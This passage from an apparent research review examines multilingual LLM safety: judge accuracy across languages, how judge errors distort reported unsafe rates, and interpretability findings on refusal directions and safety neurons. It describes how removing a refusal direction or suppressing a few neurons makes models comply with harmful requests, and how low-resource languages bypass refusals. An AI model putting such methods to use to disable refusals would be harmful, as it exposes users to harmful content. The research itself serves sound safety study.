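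The Japanese institute's full counts for 400 prompts show that the judge missed many unacceptable answers but never flagged one that humans accepted. It caught 41 of the 81 answers that humans found unacceptable for one model, and 11 of 30 for the other. A study that relied on this judge would report unsafe rates of 10.3% and 2.8%, compared with 20.3% and 7.5% based on the human labels.

Across the languages, disagreement was most often caused by answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often accepted these answers. In Telugu, for example, it accepted a step-by-step answer about a deepfake advertising campaign because the answer ended with a short section on ethics.

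The judge also mislabelled refusals. It missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the answer, but Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt "no" would seem impolite. A study that counts refusals with this judge could therefore report a gap in Farsi that comes from how refusals are worded rather than how often the model refuses. In Kiswahili, the judge missed a refusal that opened with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but overall it labelled more answers as refusals than the humans did.

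The human labels are also imperfect. Japan's annotators could see the judge's labels as they worked, which probably reduced disagreement. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly with each other on several answers. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, so up to a fifth may come from the annotators.

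Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their judge and compared its labels with those of two human evaluators on 300 answers, 30 per language. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.96 in English, 0.74 in Javanese, 0.73 in Bengali and 1.0 in Swahili. With so few answers per language, one or two disagreements change the score a lot. The evaluators also read the Swahili and Javanese answers through Google Translate, so the perfect score in Swahili is weak evidence that the judge is reliable there.

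### A gap created by the judge

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of requests in both English and another language. The English judge catches 95% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. The judge for the other language catches 70% and wrongly flags 15%. If *p* is the true unsafe rate, *s* is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and *f* is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

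$$m = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

For English and the other language, this gives

$$0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.0665$$
$$0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.15 = 0.1775$$

The study would report unsafe rates of about 6.7% and 17.8%, a gap of 11 points, even though the model behaves identically in the two languages. False alarms account for all of this gap. The weaker judge also misses more unsafe answers, but this lowers its measured rate by only about 1 point because few answers are unsafe.

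A judge like the one in the Japanese test would have the opposite effect. If it caught half of the unsafe answers and never flagged a safe one, a true unsafe rate of 10% would appear as 5%. The model would then look safer than in English, where the measured rate is 6.7%, even though its true unsafe rate is twice as high as in English.

Researchers can correct for these errors if native speakers label a sample of answers in each language, which gives estimates of *s* and *f*. Rearranging the formula then gives the true rate:

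$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

For the second language, the corrected unsafe rate is (0.1775 − 0.15) / (0.70 − 0.15), or 5%. But when the judge is weak, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can change the result substantially. An estimate of 13% instead of 15% would give an unsafe rate of 8.3%.

### Dividing a gap between its sources

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate some of these influences with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. A school exam uses students' answers to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is

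$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| θ<sub>j</sub> | How safe the model is overall |
| δ<sub>jL</sub> | How much this model's safety changes in language L |
| β<sub>i</sub> | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
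| γ<sub>L</sub> | Extra difficulty that language L adds to every prompt |
| τ<sub>iL</sub> | Extra difficulty of this particular prompt in language L |
| α<sub>i</sub> | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero for English. The data are the 1.9 million MultiJail responses described in the previous section. GPT-5.2 scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as safe.

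The median size of τ is 0.46, and the average α is 2.72. If a prompt with these values is harder to handle safely in the other language, a 95% chance of a safe response in English falls to about 84% in that language, if nothing else changes. But τ can also be negative, which means the prompt is easier to handle safely in the other language.

The equation alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls most other τ values towards zero. They tested the choice of anchors in a simulation based on their data, in which half of the prompts had language-specific gaps. Of the chosen anchors, 27% had such gaps, compared with 50% under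 random choice.

Zhang and colleagues don't divide the overall loss of safety into percentages for each source. They do report several partial results:

- **The model.** OpenAI's and Anthropic's models mostly have negative δ outside English, meaning that they are less safe there, while Grok and DeepSeek mostly have positive δ.
- **The language.** γ reaches about 0.7 in size, roughly the standard deviation of overall safety between models.
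- **The prompt.** Language and type of harm together explain only 8.2% of the variation in τ, and the rest is specific to individual prompts. Estimates of τ from two halves of the data correlated at 0.90, so they aren't just noise.
- **Translation quality.** This explains about 1% of the variation in τ. Prompts with poor translations had an average τ of 0.58, against 0.13 for good ones.
- **Culture.** Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One mentions a US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

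The 1% for translation applies only to differences between prompts within the τ term, not to the whole safety gap. If a translator made every prompt in a language slightly more awkward, or a judge was too strict or too lenient throughout a language, most of the effect would go into γ. Disagreement between judges correlates only weakly with the size of τ (0.10), but the equation has no term for judge error. The false 11-point gap in the invented example would therefore appear as a real difference in safety, mostly through γ or δ.

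A few bad items can also distort the τ results. Zhang and colleagues report that high values cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. The theft result is largely due to the hot-wiring prompt, which accounts for seven of the 15 highest values. Without those seven, the average τ for theft among the top 100 values falls from 4.0 to about 2.1, and theft drops from first to near the bottom of the 17 harm categories. The average for weapons is 2.7 and doesn't depend on this prompt, so the broader pattern may still hold.

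### The model or its filters

Many commercial systems include guard models, separate classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of the language model. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, these filters or both. Its brief covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. The Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because model failures and filter failures need different fixes. If a filter trained mostly on English misses harmful answers in Yoruba, retraining the model to refuse would not fix the filter.

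Filters could also explain part of the difference between commercial and open models described in the previous section. Researchers usually run open models without a filter, whereas a commercial system may block a request before the model sees it. Zhang and colleagues' audit of Grok contains a small hint of this. Out of 50,400 attempts in each language, xAI's interface blocked 304 in English, 114 in Swahili and 410 in Bengali. The researchers don't explain what triggered the blocks, and less than 1% of attempts were affected, so filters can't account for much of Grok's results. There are no comparable figures for other companies' systems.

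### What developers have promised to test

AI companies jointly promised to improve multilingual testing at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and India's Sarvam AI among the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One commitment concerns data on how people use AI. The other, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", covers the "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. "Effectiveness" is broad enough that a company could work towards this commitment by improving its tests of translation or medical advice, without measuring refusals. The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress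 through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting framework.

In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the voluntary commitments a major step forward but warn that they could become a box-checking exercise. They write that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark and that developers often rely on translated tests. They want companies to publish detailed results and allow independent evaluation, and they want local experts to help design the tests.

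The Frontier Model Forum is more specific about measurement. It recommends validating LLM judges separately for each language, not relying solely on machine-translated English tests, and reporting how often raters disagree. Those steps would catch many of the errors found in the joint test, but the Forum presents them as emerging practices, and its members don't have to follow them.

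## What happens inside the model when refusal fails

A model may give a harmful answer in Yoruba because it doesn't recognise the request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. Refusal rates don't distinguish between these failures, so researchers examine the model's internal activations while it reads a request. They mostly agree that refusal works similarly inside models in English, German and Chinese. They disagree about how far this extends to languages such as Hausa, Amharic and Tajik, and about which failure is more common in those languages.

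### Internal states and the refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, which is the model's internal state at that point. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers treat each list as a vector, or a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Prompts that the model processes in similar ways tend to lie close together in this space.

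To compute the refusal direction, researchers give the model a set of harmful prompts *H* and a set of harmless prompts *N*. They record the internal state **h**(*x*) for each prompt at one layer and one token, usually at or just after the end of the prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\mathbf{h}(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

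The result is an arrow from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. Any new prompt then gets a score for how far it lies along this arrow:

$$s(x) = \frac{\mathbf{h}(x)\cdot\mathbf{r}}{|\mathbf{r}|}$$

Suppose internal states had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The arrow would be (4, 0), so only the first number would affect the score, and a prompt at (4, 7) would score 4. Researchers compare two arrows by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

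Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that open models stopped refusing harmful requests when one direction in their activations was removed, and refused even harmless ones when it was added. The score is a useful diagnostic because this direction affects refusal and doesn't merely correlate with it.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. The directions differed, but those for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest.

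It is also unclear exactly what the refusal direction measures. In English, the harmful prompts are mostly those the model refuses, so the difference between the averages mixes harm detection with refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) separates the two in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, by measuring harm at the request itself and refusal at a later token. Harmful and harmless requests averaged about five standard deviations apart along the harm direction, but that direction's cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only 0.16. A model's activations can therefore shift strongly along the harm direction without moving far along the refusal direction.

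### A shared direction in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this method beyond English in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They machine-translated English prompts into 13 other languages to make the PolyRefuse dataset, which has 572 harmful test prompts per language. They call a language "safety-aligned" for a given model if the model refuses reliably in it. The refusal directions of these languages were roughly parallel, and a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai controlled refusal in the others about as well as the English one did.

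To measure how poorly models separate harmful from harmless prompts outside English, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each prompt, *a* is its average distance to prompts in its own group, *b* is its average distance to prompts in the other group, and the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A silhouette score near 1 means that the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The table gives the compliance rate and average silhouette score for five of the languages.

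| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9%, 0.50 | 9.6%, 0.39 | 0.4%, 0.31 |
| German | 3.5%, 0.22 | 13.5%, 0.24 | 1.4%, 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9%, 0.23 | 14.9%, 0.20 | 3.1%, 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0%, 0.24 | 21.0%, 0.21 | 4.5%, 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9%, 0.32 | 74.0%, 0.29 | 56.6%, 0.23 |

The three models complied with 57% to 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set. Wang and colleagues consider weak separation a key reason for such failures, but the table only partly supports this. In Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the best separation of the four languages other than English and by far the highest compliance rate. Llama complied with Yoruba requests over 20 times as often as with German ones, although its silhouette score was higher in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tight clustering of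 the harmful Yoruba prompts, which can raise the score even if the cluster isn't far from the harmless prompts. They may be right, but then the score can't identify the languages in which refusal will fail.

The finding that refusal directions are parallel across languages also depends on how the researchers chose their prompts. Before computing the direction for a language, they dropped the harmful prompts that the model showed no tendency to refuse in that language. This helps isolate refusal, but in a language where refusal usually fails, it discards most of the failures. The finding is therefore good evidence that the model represents refusal similarly across languages when it does refuse, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside the model when it answers a harmful request in Yoruba.

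### How a shared direction and a failed refusal can coexist

A model can have the same refusal direction in two languages and still refuse in only one of them. Suppose it refuses whenever a prompt's score along that direction passes 6. In English, harmful prompts average 10 and harmless ones 2. In Yoruba, harmful prompts average 5 and harmless ones 1. Harmful prompts score higher on average in both languages, but the average harmful Yoruba prompt scores below 6, so the model does not refuse it.

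Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found a similar pattern in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

The researchers then computed one direction from the high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, including many where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages, and the researchers had to add more of the direction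 there to maximize refusal. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the target language were often enough to find a better threshold for separating the two.

This seems to contradict the poor separation that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two measures can easily disagree. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ by two standard deviations along one dimension, and that both groups vary by one standard deviation in each of ten dimensions, including that one. Scores along the useful dimension give an AUC of about 0.92. The typical squared distance is 20 between prompts in the same group and 24 between prompts in different groups, so the silhouette score is about

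$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{20}{24}} \approx 0.09$$

The groups overlap heavily in the space as a whole, even though one direction tells them apart well.

The title's claim that these are "not representation failures" is too strong for some of the results. Aziz and colleagues built a correction that classifies each prompt and adds the direction to those it labels harmful, then examined the harmful prompts that the models still didn't refuse. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of these as harmless, which looks more like weak recognition of harm. In Qwen, it had correctly flagged 68%, but adding the direction didn't make the model refuse. So the balance between the two failures differs a lot between models of similar size.

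In Yoruba, Qwen's refusals also had very little to do with whether a request was harmful. It refused 43.5% of harmful requests, the highest rate among the six low-resource languages, but also 39.8% of harmless ones. In Sinhala, it refused slightly fewer harmful requests (41.4%) but only 11.6% of harmless ones.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse, so Ivanova added three more languages and repeated the method on a somewhat larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B. Belarusian has a moderate amount of data and is close to Russian. Bashkir, a Turkic language, and Tajik, a close relative of Farsi, have very little data. The last two columns show what happened when Ivanova added the English refusal direction to the model's internal states.

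| Language | Complied | Silhouette score | Complied with direction added | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% | 96% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% | 53% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% | 53% |

Compliance with harmful requests fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Calculated from these rounded rates, the relative reduction, or the share of the original compliance that disappeared, was about 96% in Belarusian and 53% in both Bashkir and Tajik. The absolute drop was about twice as large in Bashkir and Tajik as in Belarusian, but the model still complied with over 40% of the harmful requests in both. Wang and colleagues had found a similar relative reduction of 52% in Yoruba, where adding the English direction to Gemma reduced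 compliance from 58% to 28%.

In this model, separation does track compliance, except that Bashkir and Tajik are in reverse order. The Belarusian direction was also close to the English one and influenced refusal in other languages almost as well as the English direction did. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect on refusal in any language, including their own, possibly because the model refuses so rarely in these languages that the difference between the averages contains little information about refusal.

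The Bashkir result shows that the similarity between two languages' directions can be a poor guide to behaviour. At layer 30, where Ivanova measured the English direction, its cosine similarity with the Bashkir direction was about −0.01, which is typical of two random directions in a space this large. Yet adding the English direction halved compliance in Bashkir. Later layers can evidently respond to this direction even though harmful Bashkir prompts don't produce it at layer 30. The two directions were more similar at layers 35–40, and the Tajik direction was most similar to the English one at layers 20–25, so a study of only one layer could miss a signal present at others.

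The reductions in compliance don't show that the model became better at recognising harm in Tajik, because adding the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and Ivanova measured the effect only on harmful ones. The compliance rates include every answer that isn't a refusal. When Ivanova counted only successful attacks in Belarusian, the rate was 16% instead of 24.7%, and the difference could be larger in languages that the model handles worse. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than as a native speaker, and was least confident about Bashkir.

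### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about four African languages. Its dataset, LoDNA, is based on Do-Not-Answer, a set of English questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions to produce literal translations, then rewrote these as localised prompts, which can express a harm in ways that a translation from English misses.

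For each language ℓ, the researchers computed **r**<sub>ℓ</sub>, the difference between the average harmful and harmless prompts in that language. They then measured how much of the English direction it contains:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{en}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{\ell}}{\mathbf{r}_{en}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{en}} \times 100\%$$

A value of 100% means that moving from harmless to harmful prompts shifts the model as far along the English direction as it does in English. A negative value means that harmful prompts score lower on that direction than harmless ones. For literal Swahili prompts in Llama, the top of the fraction is 4.73 and the bottom is 17.32, which gives about 27%. These are the values for literal prompts at layer 16:

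| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Every value except Swahili in Llama is below 10%, and six of the 12 are negative. The retained component is the cosine similarity between the two arrows multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, so it can be low because the arrows point in different directions or because the non-English arrow is shorter. In Llama, the Swahili arrow has a cosine similarity of 0.46 to the English arrow and is about 59% as long, so it retains about 27% (0.46 × 0.59). In the other 11 pairs, the cosine similarity is between −0.15 and 0.14, so the retained component would be small even if the two arrows were the same length.

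Localising the prompts reduced the retained component in 10 of the 12 pairs, but never by more than about 3 points. The arrows for literal and localised prompts were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that models encode the harmful concept in both forms but don't connect it to refusal. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because both arrows start from the same average of harmless prompts. If the harmful questions differ from those prompts in subject or length, both arrows will share that difference, whether or not the model encodes the harm.

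There is better evidence that a model can understand a request and still fail to refuse it. In one case, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. In other cases, the models often repeated the prompt, switched languages or, in Amharic, produced corrupted text. Models split Amharic script into many small tokens, which could distort their internal states before any safety-related processing begins.

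The researchers also estimated how likely the models were to begin an answer with one of several standard refusal phrases. Averaged over the models, this probability was 3.6% for literal Hausa prompts, even though Hausa's retained component was never above 1%. It was only about 0.2% for each of the other three languages, and Swahili, the only language with a large retained component, did no better than Twi. These averages could hide a better result for Swahili in Llama, where native speakers noticed somewhat more refusals, and the phrase list misses refusals worded differently. Still, a language's alignment with the English direction is a poor predictor of how often models will refuse in it.

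### A stricter test with matched prompts

PolyRefuse takes its harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, so they can differ in subject and style as well as harm. A direction that separates them may partly reflect those other differences. The Minionese benchmark avoids much of this problem. Ifebi and colleagues replaced only the harmful phrases in each of its 385 harmful prompts to make a harmless version of similar length and structure.

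They then trained simple classifiers on the internal states of the three models in their refusal tests to tell harmful prompts from their harmless twins. In the upper three resource tiers, which include Hindi and Swahili, AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. This supports the view of Aziz and colleagues that models often detect that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. But in the later layers, AUC for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to chance, and in Guarani, harmful and harmless prompts barely formed separate groups at any layer. In these languages, the models seem to lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, so lowering the refusal threshold wouldn't be enough.

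Ifebi and colleagues also fitted a refusal direction to work across languages. In Qwen, harmful and harmless prompts were 9.7 units apart along this direction in English and 5.3 on average in other languages, or 55% of the English distance. The distance fell from 6.1 to 3.8 (62%) in Aya and from 2.8 to 0.75 (27%) in Llama. For languages in the lowest tier, it was close to zero. The researchers conclude that the refusal mechanism stays intact in low-resource languages but is "starved" of input.

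The other measurements fit this account less well. If a weak harm signal caused refusals to fail, languages with stronger harm signals should also have stronger refusal signals. The correlation between the two was positive in Qwen (0.53), as expected, but negative in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68).

The angles between languages are also hard to interpret. The classifiers' directions for detecting harm were 40–65° from the English ones in high-resource languages and 85–90° in the lowest tier. A classifier trained on 385 pairs in a space with thousands of dimensions picks up a lot of noise, which pushes the angle between any two directions towards 90°. The increase from tier to tier is informative, but angles near 90° don't prove that a model represents harm in Zulu in a completely different way.

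### Why the studies disagree

The sharpest conflict is between LoDNA and the work of Aziz and colleagues, because both tested Swahili and Amharic in Qwen 2.5 and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen, LoDNA's retained components for literal prompts were slightly negative in both languages, so harmful prompts scored a little lower than harmless ones on the English direction. But Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts usually scored higher in every language they tested.

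The choice of layer can't explain much of this conflict in Qwen, since LoDNA used layer 16 and Aziz and colleagues used layer 15. It could matter more in Llama, where LoDNA again used layer 16, Aziz and colleagues used layer 10, and Wang and colleagues found the greatest similarity between languages around layer 12. Aziz and colleagues also averaged their direction over ten languages, while LoDNA used English alone. The average should contain less that is specific to English, so it might transfer better.

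The prompts are probably a larger part of the explanation. PolyRefuse contains mostly blunt instructions to do something harmful, while LoDNA contains questions. If the direction from PolyRefuse partly detects blunt instructions, it would separate translated PolyRefuse prompts well, but that wouldn't show that the model has a general harm signal. Aziz and colleagues partly tested this by applying their classifiers to MultiJail and an Indonesian test set. Gemma's best classifier was right 93% of the time on MultiJail (averaged over harmful and harmless prompts), so it wasn't just detecting the style of PolyRefuse. Llama's reached only 65% without examples from the target language and 77% with a single one. The evidence for a general harm signal is much stronger in Gemma than in Llama, but LoDNA reports no measurements for Gemma.

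Dropping the prompts that a model isn't inclined to refuse makes refusal directions look more alike across languages, but it can't be the whole explanation. Ivanova repeated Wang and colleagues' procedure and still found directions in Bashkir and Tajik that weren't parallel to the English one.

LoDNA and Minionese also rank Swahili differently, but their results are compatible because they compared it with different languages. In Llama, Swahili was the best of LoDNA's four languages, ahead of Twi, Hausa and Amharic. Minionese grouped it with Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, which have far more data, and found that its harmful and harmless prompts were much less separated than those of the other languages in that tier.

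Running the same prompts through the same models would settle much of this. A good test would pair LoDNA's questions, which native speakers checked, with harmless counterparts like those in Minionese, measure every layer, and record whether the model refuses each prompt. Researchers could then check whether a prompt's score predicts refusal within a language, which averages over whole languages can't show.

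### Neurons shared between languages

Two studies looked for shared safety behaviour in individual neurons instead of directions. A neuron is a single unit that contributes to the model's internal state. For each language, *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identified neurons in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B that matter more for harmful prompts than for ordinary ones. Languages that shared more of these neurons with English tended to have lower compliance rates.

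When Zhang, Xie and colleagues suppressed only the safety neurons shared with English, compliance in the other languages rose by 6 to 12 points, compared with at most about 1 point for randomly chosen neurons. Suppressing all of a language's safety neurons raised compliance by 26 to 37 points, averaged over all languages including English. The shared neurons therefore account for only a minority of the total effect, although the researchers describe the collapse as similar in both cases.

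Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, found a much larger effect in the same two models. They examined a different part of each layer and kept only the neurons that ranked highly in all six of their languages (English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali), rather than using English as the reference. These neurons made up 0.12% of those examined in Qwen and 0.15% in Llama. Suppressing them raised average compliance on MultiJail from 16% to 69% in Qwen and from 27% to 72% in Llama, while suppressing the same number of random neurons changed it by about 1 to 2 points.

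This is strong evidence that refusal in these six languages relies on a common mechanism, and it suggests a plausible target for repairs that edit a few weights or layers. It provides little information about the languages in which refusal fails most. Bengali has the least data of the six, and neither study included Yoruba, Hausa or Amharic. The shared set also contains only neurons that the researchers could find in every language, so it can't show what is missing in a language where the model hardly ever refuses.

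### What small models show about larger ones

Apart from the measurement in GPT-OSS, nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't inspect the internal states of commercial models such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, and large open models are expensive to study in this way. The evidence from small models shows that a model can internally detect that a request is harmful without refusing it, and that this internal signal can disappear almost completely in languages with very little data. It doesn't establish how often either happens in much larger models.

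Behavioural tests suggest that it happens less. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, gave 1,400 harmful prompts per language to Llama 3.1 in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. These are the shares of prompts that received a harmful answer:

| Language | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six high-resource languages | 2.0% | 1.6% |
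| Average of six lower-resource languages | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| Latvian | 34.6% | 5.6% |
| Slovenian | 33.7% | 7.4% |
| Polish | 2.3% | 3.3% |

The difference between the two groups of languages shrinks from 16.5 points to 2.8. Meta released both models at the same time, so a later release date can't explain the improvement, though it might in the comparisons of old and new models on MultiJail. The test may slightly favour the larger model, because the researchers kept only prompts for which that model had produced an acceptable refusal when told to refuse. All 12 languages are European, and Latvian has far more data than Twi or Bashkir.

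The reason for the improvement is unknown. A larger model might understand Latvian better and therefore produce a stronger harm signal, or it might refuse at a weaker signal. If better understanding is the reason, size would probably help less in languages such as Guarani, which have little text for a model of any size to learn from. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model are public, so researchers could investigate this directly by comparing harm scores and refusal thresholds in the two models on the same prompts.

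## Whether other languages have a word for "moral"

Vocabulary mismatch may affect even a word as basic as "moral". English speakers use this word to distinguish rules like the one against killing from rules like the one against eating with one's fingers. Some philosophers and linguists argue that many languages have no word for this distinction, and psychologists have found that the dictionary translations of "immoral" in Mandarin and Mongolian bring to mind quite different acts from the English word. Researchers disagree about whether speakers of languages without such a word also lack the distinction.

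### The moral and conventional distinction

The psychologist Elliot Turiel devised the standard test for this distinction in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how it works. A researcher tells a child a short story in which someone breaks a rule, then asks whether the act was wrong. If the child says yes, the researcher asks whether it would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another school or country. Finally, the child explains why it was wrong.

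By the age of four, most children said that hitting someone was wrong whatever the teacher said and wherever it happened, because it hurt the other child. They said that chewing gum in class or calling a teacher by her first name was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Turiel concluded that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights, and that even young children treat them differently from conventions.

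Critics replied that this definition doesn't fit other cultures. Machery (2012), in *Delineating the Moral Domain*, describes a study in which people in Brazil and the United States read about acts that were disgusting but not harmful or unfair, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Poorer participants in both countries judged that these acts were wrong everywhere.

Harmful acts don't always produce the moral pattern either. In another study, people judged an officer who whipped a sailor for being drunk on duty. Some thought the whipping was less bad if it happened three hundred years ago, when whipping was common, than if it happened today. When defenders of Turiel's view ran similar tests, 15–20% of participants said that the wrongness of acts such as whipping or torture depended on the place or on what an authority allowed. This is evidence against Turiel's definition,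 as Machery argues, though the other 80–85% answered as Turiel would predict.

### Machery's argument from vocabulary

Edouard Machery, a philosopher, also has an argument that relies on words instead of experiments. It appears in his 2018 chapter *Morality: A Historical Invention*, and Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD “morality”*, quotes its main steps. The argument runs roughly like this:

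1. If the distinction between moral and non-moral norms were a fundamental feature of human thought, every language would have words for it, as every language does for "good", "bad" and "ought".
2. Many languages have no word for "moral", so they don't mark the difference between what is morally bad and what is bad in some other way.
3. The distinction is therefore not a fundamental feature of human thought.
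4. It is more likely "a product of particular, still ill-understood, historical circumstances".

Machery accepts that people everywhere have norms and call some acts bad. He denies only that people everywhere divide their norms into moral and nonmoral ones. His argument does not imply that any society is indifferent to murder. As for the historical circumstances, Berniūnas mentions a proposal by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that the modern idea of moral obligation comes from the medieval Christian idea of divine law. On her account, people kept the idea of a binding moral law after many of them had stopped believing in a lawgiver.

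The second premise needs better evidence than Machery gives in the 2012 article. His example is Hindi, which he says "seems" to have no translation of "moral", citing a personal communication from a colleague. *Immorality East and West* (Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, 2015) cites other psychologists who think Hindi has a near equivalent whose meaning is closer to "social norms". If they are right, Hindi has a word with a different range of meaning, which supports the argument less than having no word at all would.

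The first premise is also open to doubt, because people can draw distinctions that they have no words for. Turiel's four-year-olds distinguished hitting from chewing gum, though few could have explained what "conventional" means. Machery could reply that these children grew up among adults who drew the distinction and had words for it. He could also say that a whole community, over many generations, would coin a word for a distinction that mattered to everyone. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about how vocabularies develop, and testing it requires evidence about how people judge acts when nobody mentions the word "moral".

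### "Right", "wrong" and "moral sense"

Machery takes his claims about vocabulary from the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who studies which meanings every language can express. She counts GOOD and BAD among these shared meanings, called semantic primes, but not "right" and "wrong". This may surprise English speakers, who tend to find "wrong" a simpler word than "immoral".

*Right and Wrong* (Wierzbicka, 2002) traces how the English words "right" and "wrong" developed as a pair. "Right" originally meant "straight", as in "a right line", and later became a term of approval. It also notes that English speakers came to use "right" far more often relative to "true", and explores the hypothesis that they increasingly treated "right" and "wrong" as opposites. If so, the habit of dividing acts into right and wrong comes partly from the history of English.

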